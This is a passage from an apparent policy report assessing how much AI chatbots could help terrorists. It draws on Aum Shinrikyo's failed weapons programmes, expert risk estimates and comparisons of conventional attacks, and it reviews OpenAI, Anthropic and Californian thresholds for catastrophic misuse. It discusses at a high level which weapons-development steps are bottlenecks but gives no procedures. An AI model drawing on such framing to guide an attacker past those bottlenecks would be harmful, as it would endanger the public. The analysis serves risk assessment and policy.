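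| Weapon | What the cult had | Result | General obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | Factory-made examples and production equipment | Almost no rifles | Impatience with technical problems |
| Nerve agent | Scientists and a production plant | Several deadly attacks, the worst on the Tokyo subway | Fear of a police raid, which led the cult to dismantle its plant in 1990 |
| Biological weapons | A programme head with doctoral studies in virology | No known human casualties in attacks in 1990 and 1993 | Obtaining a dangerous organism, growing it and spreading it |

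The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult worked on both chemical and biological weapons and came to rely on the chemical ones when the biological ones failed, which is another case of substitution.

Danzig explained the difference much as Kenney did. He said, in remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), that a trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe", but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria. On this view, tacit knowledge was a bigger obstacle to making the biological weapons than the nerve agent, and a chatbot would have helped less with the biological weapons.

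Aum's failure with rifles complicates this explanation. The cult could afford a military helicopter but made almost no working guns, which gunsmiths in Danao make in village workshops. If Aum couldn't manage rifles, its failure with biological weapons is weak evidence of how hard they are to make. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups may be less inept.

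Aum also probably would not have listened to good advice. It sprayed one of its products around Tokyo even though its own tests had shown no sign that the product was toxic. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from the repeated failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek considers the biological failure "over determined", because if the cult had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. This affects how much AI could add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four steps and a group has a 10% chance of getting through each. Its chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. An adviser who makes one step certain raises this to one in 1,000. An adviser who raises every step to 50% raises it to one in 16, more than 600 times the original chance. Moderate help with every step could therefore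 matter much more than perfect help with one, provided that advice can improve the odds at every step.

Aum also had more time than most bomb plotters get. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Police foil roughly 80% of American bomb plots, but that rate may be a poor guide to how often they would stop a wealthy group that owns land, particularly if officers don't recognise what they are looking at. Police in 2026 are more alert to such signs, partly because of Aum.

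### Rare disasters and low averages

A single disaster can dominate an average, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did in the record of conventional terrorism, and an epidemic could be far worse. A low figure from past attacks is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Righetti estimates that expected deaths from lone attackers trying to start an epidemic would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year worldwide if AI gave people substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody took further precautions. The median estimates of six experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Almost every year would have no such deaths. Even at the higher risk, which Righetti puts at about 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in a decade. At the lower risk the chance would be about 98.5%, so ten years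 without an epidemic would barely help anyone tell which risk the world faced.

Critics can reply that nobody can check such estimates. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and an analyst could justify almost any precaution by multiplying a small guess by a large one. This is a good reason not to treat 14,000 as a forecast. But the average from guns and bombs is still a poor guide, because it leaves out the outcome in dispute, an attack that kills thousands.

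The objection is stronger for some weapons than for others. A bomb or a cloud of gas harms the people near it, and anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, but a contagious disease can reach people far from the attack. The bomb record is therefore a fairly good guide to the scale of small chemical attacks but a poor guide to the scale of a deliberate epidemic. A nuclear explosion could also kill thousands, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the knowledge needed is extensive and classified and that the materials are very hard to get. AI advice would do little to make the materials easier to get.

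### Is expertise a tighter bottleneck?

AI has more room to help where fewer people can already do the work. About 55% of attempted terrorist bombings in US federal cases succeeded, so making every attempt succeed would multiply successes by only about 1.8. Righetti assumes that only about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could make a virus in a laboratory without advanced AI, so that share could grow up to 100 times. In the scenario with AI it rises to 11%, an increase of about 11 times, which is far more than is possible for bombings.

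But the comparison exaggerates the difference. The 55% is a share of people who had already built a bomb and avoided arrest, while the 1% is a share of all graduates in these subjects, most of whom would never try. The share of all graduates who could build a working bomb is unknown and may also be low.

Wide room for improvement doesn't show that AI will provide the improvement, either. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 didn't clearly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Later models give better advice, so the objection is stronger in late 2026 than during the trial, but no one has tested how much stronger.

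Some terrorists have the education to use such advice. Bergen and a colleague examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets between 1993 and 2005. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. These plots were exceptionally successful, so such degrees are probably less common among ordinary plotters. Still, some real attackers have resembled the graduates in Righetti's model.

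### Would attackers still choose simple weapons?

Those 79 men used bombs and hijacked aircraft, but past choices reflect what was feasible at the time. Few people printed guns while the designs were crude, and many more did once the designs improved. If AI made a pathogen as easy to produce as a pipe bomb, a preference for bombs in 2005 would be weak evidence of what attackers would choose.

Bergen thinks the barriers may now be falling. He cites an August 2026 announcement by Stanford University scientists that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, none of them dangerous to people. He also takes the current warnings more seriously than those of 2002 because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. We can't learn much about terrorists from either point, because the Stanford team had a university laboratory and AI executives know more about their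 models than about what an attacker wants.

Simple weapons may also stay popular even if complicated ones become easier to make, because an attacker can test a rifle, see at once whether it works and choose whom to shoot. Islamic State could make crude chemical weapons but still killed mainly with guns and explosives. Former Boko Haram members described many uses of AI, but according to Bergen none involved weapons of mass destruction.

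That reply is convincing about most attackers, but not all. Aum kept working on germs through years of failure, and people have kept trying ricin for half a century despite its poor results. Some attackers evidently want such a weapon for its own sake. If AI led one attacker in a thousand to switch from guns to a contagious disease, a survey of attackers' choices would look much the same, but expected deaths could be far higher.

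### Boston and Oklahoma City, San Bernardino and Paris

Attackers can kill hundreds or even thousands of people without CBRN weapons. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI developers' fixation on such weapons has led them to neglect the more likely danger of better conventional attacks. He asks what would happen if attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing became as effective as the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, or if attacks like the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, became as complex as the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the difference within each pair largely to "knowledge, planning, and logistics", and AI can help with all three.

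Brobst attributes the deadlier bombing to better access to information, but the Boston brothers had better access than the Oklahoma City bomber. They had the internet and a magazine written for beginners, while he, eighteen years earlier, relied on books and military training. He also had an accomplice, months to gather materials and a place to experiment. The Oslo bomber likewise taught himself to build a large vehicle bomb, and it killed eight people. The Oklahoma City bomb was of the same general kind but killed about twenty times as many, which suggests that the target and chance also matter a great deal.

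Much of the gap between the San Bernardino and Paris attacks comes from the number of attackers. Two people carried out the first and about ten carried out the second, so deaths per attacker were 7 and about 13. Of the ninefold difference in deaths, a factor of five comes from having more attackers and a factor of slightly less than two from everything else, including training, planning and the targets. This split is rough, since ten men in several places can also divide the police response more than two can. But the lone gunmen at Pulse and on Utøya each killed far more people than the average Paris attacker did, and both attacks happened before chatbots existed.

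Above all, the Paris attackers had an organisation behind them. Islamic State had money, people with combat experience, and contacts who could move them across Europe. The 11 September attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people without a bomb or a CBRN weapon, took 19 hijackers and years of support from al-Qaeda. AI could help such a group coordinate and might replace a planner or translator, but it can't supply ten people willing to die.

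Brobst is more persuasive about organised groups that already have people and weapons. In his example, militants capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and use AI to translate the manual. Information is what they lack. Former Boko Haram members say they used chatbots to identify captured equipment. In such cases AI would make an existing force more effective, rather than make two amateurs as capable as the cell that attacked Paris.

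He wants developers to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats. Developers already give conventional weapons some attention. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* lists conventional weapons development among seven areas where the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. But detecting such misuse is a weaker measure than making a model's release depend on the risk of it.

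### Where developers and laws draw the line

The formal rules distinguish conventional from catastrophic harm by the number of victims and the type of weapon. OpenAI's framework of May 2026, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers the risk of a model playing a material part in a single incident that causes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses". The bombings in Oklahoma City, Madrid and London and the shootings in Paris all killed more than 50 people. But the framework lists only four categories: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. If a chatbot helped someone kill 60 people with a conventional bomb, the attack would exceed the fatality threshold but fall outside all four categories.

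California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its figure of 50. Its weapons provision likewise covers only expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The Act also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Its baseline is therefore public information, whether or not the person could have found or used it.

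OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the outcome is "net new", meaning the same kind of attacker couldn't achieve it at that scale or cost with tools such as those available in 2021. These definitions may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

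Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026, still listed as current on 2 December) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher one covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A footnote specifies weapons whose effects could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

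OpenAI's 2026 document divides CBRN assistance into three tiers. The documents differ in what they compare the AI with.

| Threshold | Who gets help, and with what | Baseline it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, making or obtaining and using chemical or biological weapons | None stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
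| OpenAI, tier 1 | Anyone, with "minimal advantage", or experts, with minor uplift | Public information or search engines |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background, creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or an AI that completes the whole production process without human intervention | None stated |

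The same model can show less uplift against a 2023 baseline than a 2021 one, because only the 2023 baseline includes chatbots. The difference may be small in practice, because the RAND trial found no significant effect from summer 2023 models. A missing baseline, as in Anthropic's lower threshold, is a bigger problem, because whether AI can "significantly help" someone depends on what else that person could use.

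None of these thresholds depends on how often people have attempted such attacks, so evidence from guns and bombs can't show whether a model has crossed one. That evidence can help with the next step, estimating how many people who received the model's help would go on to attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic already treat some models as past the threshold for helping novices with known weapons. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic does so with several models, and agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher threshold. These decisions aren't measurements of uplift. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.
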